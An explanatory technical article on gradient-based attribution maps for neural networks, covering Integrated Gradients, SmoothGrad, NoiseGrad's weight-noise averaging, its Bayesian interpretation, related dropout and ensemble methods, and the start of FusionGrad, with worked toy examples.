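# Weight-noise and hybrid noise-averaging attribution methods: NoiseGrad, FusionGrad and noisy Integrated Gradients

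## Gradient attribution maps and averaging over noisy inputs

An attribution map scores each input feature of a neural network by how much it matters to one of the network's outputs. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is a picture that is bright where the scores are high. Researchers use these maps to check what a trained model relies on. Many maps are computed from the network's gradient, and on photographs these tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed reducing the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the network's weights instead, and also introduces FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the image and the weights. Other hybrids add noise to Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients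 along a line between two inputs.

### The gradient map

Let $f(x; W)$ be the score that a classifier with learned weights $W$ gives to one class for the input $x$, a list of $d$ features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The classifier has one such score per class, so a map always belongs to a particular class, usually the one the network predicts. The gradient map is the list of partial derivatives

$$\nabla_x f(x; W) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} \right).$$

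In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain the entries through a brute-force calculation that changes one pixel by a tiny amount, runs the network again, and divides the change in the score by the change in the pixel. This takes one run per pixel, plus one for the original image. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, yields all $d$ entries from one forward and one backward pass.

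A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the score, and a negative entry means that dimming it raises the score. Whether to keep the sign depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues kept it for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, and dropped it for photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background can produce gradients of opposite sign. They also capped the map's values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have gradients so large that the rest of the map would otherwise appear almost black.

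The gradient gives the output's exact rate of change at a point but no information about the effect of larger changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem with a one-unit network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, even though $x$ is the only feature and the whole output depends on it. This is usually called saturation.

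### Why the gradient jumps between neighbouring inputs

Saturation would make important features appear dark, but it does not explain speckle, which is more commonly attributed to ReLU units. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a single linear function on each, as *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) describes. The gradient is therefore constant within a region and changes abruptly at the border with the next.

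One ReLU and two features are enough to see it. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and let both features range from 0 to 4. Wherever $x_1$ is the smaller feature the gradient map is $(1, 0)$; wherever $x_2$ is smaller it is $(0, 1)$. The inputs $(2.0, 2.1)$ and $(2.1, 2.0)$ are close neighbours with the same output, 2.0, and their maps have nothing in common.

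Smilkov and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a real image classifier. They added one sample of Gaussian noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01, too small for a person to notice. They then tracked the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line between the two images. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest entry of the whole gradient.

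Depth makes this worse, at least in untrained networks. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues proved in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that in a plain feedforward ReLU network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. With ten layers it is below a thousandth, and in their plots the gradient of a 24-layer network looks like white noise. In residual networks, whose connections skip over layers, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with batch normalization and suitable rescaling. The proofs hold for random initial weights, and they expect shattering to decrease during training, so the results don't give the correlation in a trained classifier.

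The speckle may not be an artefact. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists the hypothesis that noisy maps faithfully describe what the network does, alongside the hypothesis that the gradient is discontinuous. Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that pixels scattered over the image might really be central to the network's decision. If so, a method that removes the speckle also removes information and makes the map worse.

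### Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with saturation by collecting gradients over a long distance. It needs a second input $x'$, the reference input, which stands for "feature absent"; for images Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

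Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the input, then multiplies each entry by the change in its feature between the two. For the saturated one-unit network, with $x = 2$ and $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is $1/2$ and the change in the feature is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

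That agreement is general. By the chain rule, the scores add up to the integral of the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness, and the plain gradient lacks it. Completeness requires $f$ to be continuous and the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. For a ReLU network, the gradient condition can fail only if the line runs along a border between pieces. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points and can use completeness to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value.

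At the input $(1, 3)$, the output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is 1. On the line from the reference input $(0, 0)$, the first feature is the smaller one throughout, so the gradient stays at $(1, 0)$ and the IG map is $(1, 0)$, which gives all the credit to $x_1$. On the line from the reference input $(3, 1)$, the two features are equal at the halfway point. The gradient is $(0, 1)$ before that point and $(1, 0)$ after it, so the average is $(1/2, 1/2)$. The first feature changes by $-2$ and the second by $+2$, so the map is $(-1, 1)$. Its entries sum to 0 because the output is 1 at both ends.

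Neither map is wrong, because each divides up the change in the model's output from a different reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ from the reference $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the reference $(1, 0)$. In practice, choosing a reference is difficult, and even black, the standard choice for images, has a drawback. A black pixel equals the reference, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and the IG map for a classifier that recognizes a black camera never highlights the camera's black parts.

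Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the single choice by averaging over many. Their Expected Gradients (EG) is Integrated Gradients averaged over reference inputs drawn from a data distribution $D$, normally the training set:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left( (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

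Writing both averages as one expectation allows the method to be estimated with little computation, because it avoids computing a full integral for each reference. Each sample consists of a random training example $x'$ and a position $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the estimate is the mean of the bracketed expression over these samples. The scores sum to the output at $x$ minus the mean output over the reference inputs, which is a modified form of completeness.

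If the data consist of the two references above, each with probability one half, the EG map of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ is the mean of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which is $(0, 1/2)$. The function equals 1 at the input and averages $1/2$ over the references, and the scores sum to the difference. The first feature received all the credit when the reference was the origin, but now receives none. With averaging, the scores depend on the composition of the dataset instead of on one arbitrarily chosen reference.

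### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad (SG) stays near the input. It has three steps: add Gaussian noise to $x$, compute the gradient map of the noisy copy, and, after $N$ repetitions, average the maps. As a formula,

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f(x + \xi_i; W), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where every feature receives its own independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues state $\sigma$ as a share of the input's range, from the smallest value to the largest, and recommend 10 to 20%. For pixel values between 0 and 255 that is a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 51, plainly visible grain. Beyond about 50 samples they saw little further change.

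For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with features between 0 and 4, noise of 10% means $\sigma = 0.4$. At $(2.0, 2.1)$, about 57% of the noisy copies have the smaller value in the first feature, so with many samples the SmoothGrad map approaches $(0.57, 0.43)$. At $(2.1, 2.0)$ it approaches $(0.43, 0.57)$. These neighbouring points have similar SmoothGrad maps, although their plain gradients were opposites. At $(1, 3)$, far from the border, 10% noise leaves the map at $(1, 0)$ to two decimals, and 20% noise moves it to $(0.96, 0.04)$. Averaging does little to correct saturation in the one-unit network at $x = 2$. With a range of 0 to 2 and 20% noise, only about 0.6% of noisy copies reach the sloping part of the function, so the averaged gradient is 0.006, where IG gives 1.

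When gradients change sign, it matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's derivative is $+1$ in half the noisy copies and $-1$ in the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that only the signed average is the gradient of a definite function, $f$ blurred with Gaussian noise. Papers use the same name for both versions.

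*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) gives a statistical explanation for why averaging should help. If the gradient contains a component like white noise, averaging over many points shrinks that component and keeps the rest. The noise added to the input must then be large enough to move the copies out of the linear piece that contains $x$, since all points within the piece share one gradient, and the size of that piece varies between inputs. Bykov and colleagues add a second effect. They found that noise of 10 to 20% is enough to push inputs across the decision boundary, with a significant drop in accuracy, and infer that SmoothGrad also gathers gradients from the steep region around the boundary, including points where the network would give a different answer.

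The original 2017 experiments do not show which of these accounts is right, because Smilkov and colleagues evaluated the maps by eye. They worked with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a small network for handwritten digits. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent, meaning more confined to the object, than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the ReLUs, gave sharper maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and checked whether the colours separated the animals. They used no numerical score because they held that none was available without a ground truth for what a map should show.

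The recommended noise range of 10 to 20% also rests on visual judgment. Maps in this range seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the image, though Smilkov and colleagues noted that the best level varies with the input. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that such judgments are prone to confirmation bias, because people prefer a map that highlights the object they would look at themselves, whether or not the network relies on it. If a classifier recognizes cows by the meadow, its map should highlight the meadow, but a viewer would rate that map poorly.

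### Two meanings of "baseline", and the choices in an averaging method

The word "baseline" has two meanings in these papers. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the starting point of the line in Integrated Gradients, such as a black image. Bykov and colleagues use it for the map computed without noise, against which they compare the noisy methods. A paper that adds noise to Integrated Gradients can need both senses in one sentence, so here "reference input" always means the first and "plain map" the second.

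Bykov and colleagues also supply a notation that covers the whole family. They write $E(x, f(\cdot; W))$ for the map that any attribution method $E$ produces for the input $x$ and the network $f$ with weights $W$. Putting $E$ in place of the gradient in SmoothGrad's formula gives

$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\left(x + \xi_i, f(\cdot; W)\right),$$

and $E$ is then the base method, which can be the gradient, Integrated Gradients or something else. The formula leaves three things to choose. One is what to perturb, since both $x$ and $W$ appear in it and either can take noise. Another is the distribution of the noise, including its size, and the last is the base method itself. SmoothGrad in its original form perturbs the input, with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every feature, and averages plain gradients. NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and multiplies each weight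 by a random factor with mean 1.

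## NoiseGrad: averaging over perturbed weights

NoiseGrad (NG) makes many slightly altered copies of one trained network, computes a map with each copy, and averages the maps. For any base method $E$, Bykov and colleagues define it as

$$E_{\mathrm{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} E\left(x, f(\cdot; W^{(i)})\right), \qquad W^{(i)} = W \odot \eta^{(i)}, \quad \eta^{(i)} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{1}, \sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 I).$$

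The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, so every weight gets its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$. At $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$, about two thirds of the weights change by less than 20%, and roughly one in twenty changes by more than 40%. The procedure is:

1. Store a copy of the trained weights.
2. Draw a factor for each weight from $\mathcal{N}(1, \sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2)$ and multiply.
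3. Compute the map for $x$ with the noisy network, keeping to the class chosen at the start even if the noisy network would now predict another.
4. Restore the stored weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $M$ maps, then average them.

Without step 4, the noise would accumulate, because each round would multiply weights that earlier rounds had already changed. At $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$, the combined factor on a weight would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 after 25 rounds.

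The network $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has four weights, each equal to 1 or $-1$. A noisy copy computes

$$\eta_1 x_1 - \eta_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta_3 x_1 - \eta_4 x_2).$$

The ReLU now switches on where $\eta_3 x_1 > \eta_4 x_2$, so each copy has its border in a slightly different place. The copy's gradient is $(\eta_1, 0)$ when the ReLU is off and $(\eta_1 - \eta_2\eta_3, \, \eta_2\eta_4)$ when it is on. At the input $(2.0, 2.1)$ with $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$, the ReLU is on in about 43% of the copies, and the average gradient approaches $(0.51, 0.37)$ as the number of copies grows. At $(2.1, 2.0)$ it approaches $(0.37, 0.51)$. The plain gradients at these two neighbours were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so weight noise makes the maps more similar, much as input noise did. At $(1, 3)$, far from the border, the map stays at $(1, 0)$ to two decimals. Near the border,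 the entries add up to 0.89, whereas SmoothGrad's added up to 1. The sum is lower because the ReLU is on more often in copies with a large $\eta_3$ and a small $\eta_4$, which lowers both entries.

In the formula, $W$ stands for all the learned weights. Bykov and colleagues make no exception for biases or for batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales activations with a stored mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. Implementers have to decide how to treat them. In PyTorch, the library they used, a loop over a model's parameters includes the biases and the learned scales and shifts, but not the stored means and variances, which PyTorch keeps separately. A noisy network then normalizes its activations with statistics from the original network, and this mismatch adds to the disturbance.

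Adding noise to the biases as well as the weights can change an attribution map. For the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the plain gradient is 0. With $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$ again, the averaged gradient is about 0.007 if both the weight and the bias inside the ReLU are perturbed, and about 0.003 if only the weight is. Both values are close to SmoothGrad's 0.006 and far below the Integrated Gradients score of 1, so weight noise does not fix saturation.

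### Why the noise is multiplicative

Bykov and colleagues justify multiplicative noise mainly by its similarity to dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Multiplicative noise also has some properties that are missing from the simpler alternative of adding Gaussian noise of the same variance to every weight.

Multiplicative noise leaves zero weights at zero. If pruning has set 90% of a network's connections to zero, additive noise would restore all of them, and the attribution map would then average over densely connected networks that have little to do with the pruned one.

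The other has to do with a symmetry of ReLU networks. Consider a hidden unit with incoming weight $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$, which contributes $v \, \mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$ to the next layer. For any positive $c$,

$$\frac{v}{c} \, \mathrm{ReLU}(c w x + c b) = v \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w x + b),$$

because a positive factor passes straight through a ReLU. The two sets of weights give the same function, and it is largely an accident of initialization and training which of them a network ends up with. Multiplicative noise preserves the equality. The factor $c$ comes out of the ReLU as before and cancels, whatever the random factors are:

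$$\frac{v}{c} \eta_v \, \mathrm{ReLU}(c w \eta_w x + c b \eta_b) = v \eta_v \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w \eta_w x + b \eta_b).$$

With additive noise $\varepsilon$ on the two weights, the rescaled unit computes

$$\left(\frac{v}{c} + \varepsilon_v\right) \mathrm{ReLU}\left((c w + \varepsilon_w) x + c b\right) = (v + c\,\varepsilon_v) \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\left(w + \frac{\varepsilon_w}{c}\right) x + b\right),$$

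which amounts to $c$ times as much noise on the outgoing weight of the original unit and $1/c$ times as much on the incoming one. If $w = v = 1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, both weights vary by 10%. After rescaling with $c = 10$, the incoming weight is 10 and varies by 1%, and the outgoing weight is 0.1 and varies by 100%. Two networks that agree on every input would get different averaged maps.

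Multiplicative noise doesn't fully remove this kind of dependence. Splitting a hidden unit into two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, again leaves the function unchanged. But the copies receive independent noise factors whose fluctuations partly cancel, so the variance contributed by the outgoing weights falls by half. A NoiseGrad map therefore depends on how the network implements its function as well as on the function itself. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient has no such dependence, because it uses only the gradients of $f$ near $x$.

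### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

SmoothGrad users can set the noise level as a share of the input's range. Weights have no comparable range, and the same $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ disturbs a deep network more than a shallow one. In a plain feedforward network, each path from a pixel to the output passes through one weight per layer, so noise multiplies the path's signal by one random factor per layer. With $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.2$, the product of these factors has a standard deviation of 0.47 over five layers and 1.01 over eighteen. Much of this variation averages out across the network's many paths, but how much depends on the architecture.

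Bykov and colleagues therefore tune the noise by its effect on accuracy. They define the relative accuracy drop at noise level $\sigma$ as

$$\mathrm{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)},$$

where $\mathrm{ACC}(0)$ is the accuracy of the trained network and $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. The drop is thus the share of above-chance accuracy that the noise destroys. They recommend raising $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ until it reaches about 5%, on the hypothesis that useful maps come from noisy models whose decision boundaries lie close to the input.

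A ResNet-9 in the experiments classifies ten digits with a test accuracy of 0.985. Chance is 0.1, so its accuracy above chance is 0.885. Keeping 95% of that and adding chance back gives a target of about 0.941, so accuracy should fall by 4.4 percentage points rather than 5. The same calculation gives a target of 0.827 for the LeNet, a small older architecture with a test accuracy of 0.865. Subtracting chance matters more when there are fewer classes. A two-class model with the same accuracy as the ResNet-9 would have a target of 0.961.

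The figure of 5% comes from a plot of localization against accuracy drop. Bykov and colleagues built a dataset called CMNIST by pasting handwritten digits onto small photographs, and trained several architectures on it. They then measured how well the NoiseGrad maps ranked the pixels around the digit above the others, averaging over 200 test images. The score generally rose until the accuracy drop reached about 5% and then declined. In one example from this dataset, the maps improved up to $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.4$, beyond which the networks lost their predictive ability and the maps became noisy. At 0.4, about 0.6% of the random factors are negative and flip the sign of their weight, which almost never happens at 0.2.

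Because localization on CMNIST determined the threshold, good localization on CMNIST at that threshold is weak evidence for the method. The rule also requires labelled test data, and Bykov and colleagues recommend accuracy as the measure only when the classes are balanced. They define $\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma)$ as the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$, which most naturally means the typical accuracy of a single noisy network. Averaging the noisy networks' outputs before measuring accuracy would probably produce a smaller drop, because averaging cancels some of the errors, and the rule would then choose a higher noise level.

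The NoiseGrad paper recommends 25 to 50 samples. The averaged map is a Monte Carlo estimate of an integral over all possible weight perturbations, so its standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of samples. With 25 noisy models, the random error in a pixel's score is a fifth of the standard deviation between single models, and halving that error takes 100 models. This rate doesn't depend on the number of weights, although the standard deviation may. The recommendation is based on visual inspection of two randomly chosen photographs, whose maps stopped changing visibly at 25 samples. Smilkov and colleagues, also judging by eye, found about 50 samples sufficient for SmoothGrad.

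### Cost

NoiseGrad draws a random number for every weight, whereas SmoothGrad draws one for every input feature. Let $E$ now be the time needed to compute one map, $F$ the time needed to draw a random number and apply it, $D$ the number of input features and $P$ the number of weights. SmoothGrad with $N$ samples then takes $O(N(E + DF))$ time, and NoiseGrad with $M$ samples takes $O(M(E + PF))$. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights and takes about 150,000 input values, so $P$ is nearly 80 times $D$.

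With equal numbers of samples, NoiseGrad takes

$$\frac{E + PF}{E + DF}$$

times as long as SmoothGrad. If computing a map is so expensive that $E$ is far larger than $PF$, the noise hardly matters and the ratio is close to 1. If maps are cheap and $E$ is smaller than $PF$, the noise dominates and the ratio is large. The slowdown should therefore be greatest for fast base methods such as the plain gradient.

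Bykov and colleagues reach the same conclusion in words, but the inequalities printed beside it look reversed. They give $E > PF$ for the gradient and $E < PF$ for Integrated Gradients, which their own timings contradict. On ResNet-18 with a GPU and 100 samples, NoiseGrad took roughly 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad for the plain gradient and twice as long for Integrated Gradients. If $DF$ is negligible, $PF$ is therefore about 6.5 times $E$ for the gradient and about equal to $E$ for Integrated Gradients. On a CPU, where computing the map takes most of the time, they found NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad about equally fast.

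These timings are for maps computed separately. Processing many images in a batch can avoid most of the extra time, because each noisy network can be reused for the whole batch. For $B$ images the total time is $O(M(BE + PF))$, so adding noise takes a smaller share of the time per image as $B$ grows. But all images in the batch then share the same $M$ networks, so the random errors in their maps are no longer independent.

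### The noise as a Bayesian posterior

Bykov and colleagues present the noisy weights as approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian learning starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which gives the posterior $p(W \mid \mathcal{D})$. Weight settings that explain the data well have a high posterior density. Ordinary training with a standard loss and weight decay searches for the single setting where this density peaks. Averaging maps over the posterior would also account for the other settings that fit the data nearly as well, which might rely on somewhat different features.

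Bykov and colleagues aim for a tempered posterior with a temperature $T$ above 1, whose density is proportional to $p(W \mid \mathcal{D})^{1/T}$. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes poorly fitting weights more likely. An exact posterior would mostly yield networks that fit the data about as well as the trained one. The researchers want some of the decision boundaries to move close to the input, so they deliberately use more spread than the data justify.

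The Laplace approximation is the usual way to approximate a posterior around a trained network. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at those weights. Weights that the fit is sensitive to have high curvature, so they get little variance. Raising the temperature to $T$ multiplies the covariance by $T$.

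NoiseGrad's distribution is also a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is diagonal, with the entry $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 w_j^2$ for weight $w_j$. It would equal a tempered Laplace approximation with a diagonal $H$ only if

$$H_{jj} = \frac{T}{\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 w_j^2}$$

for every weight, that is, if the curvature were inversely proportional to the squared weight. Nothing in training guarantees this. If one weight is ten times as large as another, NoiseGrad lets it move ten times as far, however strongly the loss depends on it. A weight near zero hardly moves at all, even if the data say nothing about its value.

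The approximation has some support, because multiplicative noise, unlike additive noise of equal size, at least scales correctly when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled. If the incoming weights grow by a factor of $c$ and the outgoing ones shrink by the same factor, the curvature of the data-fitting part of the loss along an incoming weight falls by a factor of $c^2$. The variance in a Laplace approximation without the prior therefore grows by a factor of $c^2$, and so does the multiplicative noise variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 w_j^2$.

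Bykov and colleagues compared NoiseGrad with two versions of the Laplace approximation. The diagonal version keeps one variance per weight and ignores correlations. The Kronecker-factored version (KFAC) approximates the curvature within each layer as a product of two small matrices, which retains some correlations between the layer's weights. Both versions require computing second-order statistics over the dataset, but not retraining the model.

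The first test was a one-dimensional regression problem with 250 training and 150 test points, using a network with two hidden layers of 10 units. The standard of comparison was 1,000 networks drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples a posterior much more accurately but takes much more computation. The noise levels were tuned so that NoiseGrad and both Laplace versions had about the same test loss. The paper then plots the spread of the predictions and describes NoiseGrad's estimate of the uncertainty as similar to the others, though not quite as precise.

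In the second test they compared maps from a ResNet-18 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with object outlines. They used $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.1$ for NoiseGrad and again matched the Laplace versions to NoiseGrad in average performance. The maps looked only slightly different, and their localization scores were comparable.

With the amount of disturbance held equal, three different Gaussians around the trained weights gave nearly the same maps. This supports using noise that takes little compute in place of noise that takes a lot. It is weaker support for calling the distribution a posterior, because the shape of the Gaussian made little difference and the comparison on photographs included no accurate posterior samples. In practice, nobody computes the temperature $T$. The accuracy-drop rule sets $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$ directly, and $T$ only describes the outcome.

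### Dropout averaging, ensembles and the claim to be first

*BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018) averaged gradient scores over random versions of a network's weights and interpreted the average as an expectation over the Bayesian posterior. Three years later, Bykov and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously used this kind of randomness in explainable AI, but *BayesGrad* already had.

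Akita and colleagues worked with networks that predict the properties of chemical compounds. A molecule enters such a network as a graph, with a list of numbers describing each atom. The importance of an atom is the length of the gradient with respect to its numbers, and BayesGrad averages this length over networks sampled with dropout:

$$\bar{s}_i = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p(W \mid \mathcal{D})} \left\| \frac{\partial f(\phi; W)}{\partial \phi_i} \right\|,$$

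where $\phi_i$ holds the numbers for atom $i$. They perturbed the weights mainly because chemical datasets are often small or dominated by one class, which leaves the learned weights uncertain. They also argued that input noise makes little sense in chemistry. A photograph with some grain is still a photograph, but atoms are discrete, and a noisy description of a carbon atom describes no atom at all. They expected the same problem with the word vectors used in language processing. This objection to input noise is a better argument for weight noise than any drawn from images, where both kinds of noise are available.

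Akita and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer. They took 11,757 training compounds from a toxicity database and trained a network to detect pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. A good map should give the highest scores to the atoms in the ring. With all the training data, every method they tried did well. To make the task harder, they trained 30 networks on random subsets of 1,000 compounds each and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the ring's atoms rank above the others. The plain gradient scored 0.506 on average, SmoothGrad 0.514, BayesGrad 0.544, and a version of BayesGrad that also added input noise 0.536. The standard deviation over the 30 networks fell from 0.042 with SmoothGrad to 0.019 with BayesGrad. Akita and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but it is modest, and the greater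 consistency between networks is arguably more interesting.

The operation is the same as in NoiseGrad, but the noise differs. Dropout multiplies by 0 or by a constant. If it drops a fraction $p$ and scales up the rest to keep the mean at 1, the random factor has variance $p/(1-p)$. Dropping half the units gives a standard deviation of 1, and NoiseGrad's 0.2 corresponds to dropping just under 4%. Standard dropout also removes all the weights leaving a unit together, whereas NoiseGrad's factors are independent. The Bayesian interpretation of dropout requires a network trained with dropout, so Akita and colleagues had to add it to the architectures they used. NoiseGrad can start from any trained network. BayesGrad also averages gradient lengths, which can't be negative, so gradients of opposite sign never cancel. In NoiseGrad they can cancel if the base method $E$ keeps the sign.

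Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen came close to the same idea in their work on medical images. In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation* (2018), they trained networks to outline polyps in pictures of the colon. They used dropout to estimate how uncertain the predicted outline was, and Guided Backpropagation to show which pixels mattered, but did not combine the two. The journal version, *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* (2020), combines them as Monte Carlo Guided Backpropagation, which computes a Guided Backpropagation map in each of $T$ passes with a different dropout mask. The printed formula is an average over these maps, but in practice Wickstrøm and colleagues reported the standard deviation at each pixel, as a measure of how certain its importance is. NoiseGrad users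 could have both, since the standard deviation can be computed from the same $M$ maps as the average with almost no extra computation.

The NoiseGrad paper cites an earlier study by some of the same authors in which information about the posterior improved attribution maps, so averaging over random weights was not new in 2021. Bykov and colleagues added a version that needs neither dropout nor retraining, a rule for setting the noise, and much broader tests on image classifiers.

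Ensembles of separately trained networks are less closely related to NoiseGrad. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, trained several networks from different random initial weights and computed a map with each. The inputs were time series such as heart recordings. The maps came from class activation mapping, which scores each time step from the activations of the last convolutional layer. They scaled every map to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, so that no network could dominate. NoiseGrad's formula does not do this, so a noisy model with unusually steep gradients counts for more. Wickstrøm and colleagues also proposed a filter that sets a time step's score to zero if it varies more between networks than the score of the average time step does.

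For a test with a known answer, they generated wave-like series of 250 steps, each with an upward or downward spike, and counted nine steps in and around the spike as relevant. The ensemble found the relevant steps more accurately than a single network did. Its maps also changed less when they repeated the whole procedure from new initial weights.

That last result concerns a kind of uncertainty that NoiseGrad can't measure. Two training runs may produce networks that have the same accuracy but rely on different features. NoiseGrad's copies are all perturbations of one trained network, so their agreement on a pixel doesn't show that a retrained network would use it too. An ensemble does give evidence on this, but it requires training $M$ networks. That is practical for small clinical datasets, where small networks are enough, but much less so for large image classifiers. Also, someone who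 wants to know why a particular deployed network gave its answer may not want an average over other networks.

### Activation maximization

Attribution maps explain the output for one given input. Activation maximization instead looks for an input that excites some part of the network as strongly as possible, such as the unit for the class "pug". Starting from noise or a neutral image, an optimizer adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation, and the final picture should show what the unit responds to. SmoothGrad was designed to average maps around a given input, and this task has none. Weight noise carries over directly. Bykov and colleagues draw $M$ noisy networks and maximize the average activation,

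$$\underset{x \in \mathcal{C}}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} g(x, W^{(i)}),$$

where $g$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\mathcal{C}$ is a restricted set of images.

The restriction is needed because an unconstrained optimizer tends to find adversarial inputs, which activate the unit strongly but are meaningless to a person. Averaging could also help, because a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one set of weights should lose some of its effect when the weights change, while fur or a snout should still activate the unit in most of the copies. Bykov and colleagues are more cautious and say they expect averaging to stabilize the image.

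They tried the averaged objective on the class scores of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using an existing feature-visualization method. They found the resulting pictures more vivid and more meaningful than those from the single network. For pugs and Persian cats, they also varied the number of optimization steps and saw the improvement even with few steps. They judged the pictures by eye, without a numerical measure or a panel of viewers. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, likewise found that stochastic ensembling improves the visual quality of feature visualizations, and notes that it requires considerable extra computation.

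## FusionGrad: noise in the inputs and the weights together

FusionGrad (FG) draws $M$ noisy copies of the network, as NoiseGrad does, and $N$ noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. It runs every noisy input through every noisy network and averages all the maps:

$$E_{\mathrm{FG}}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} E\left(x + \xi_j, f(\cdot; W^{(i)})\right),$$

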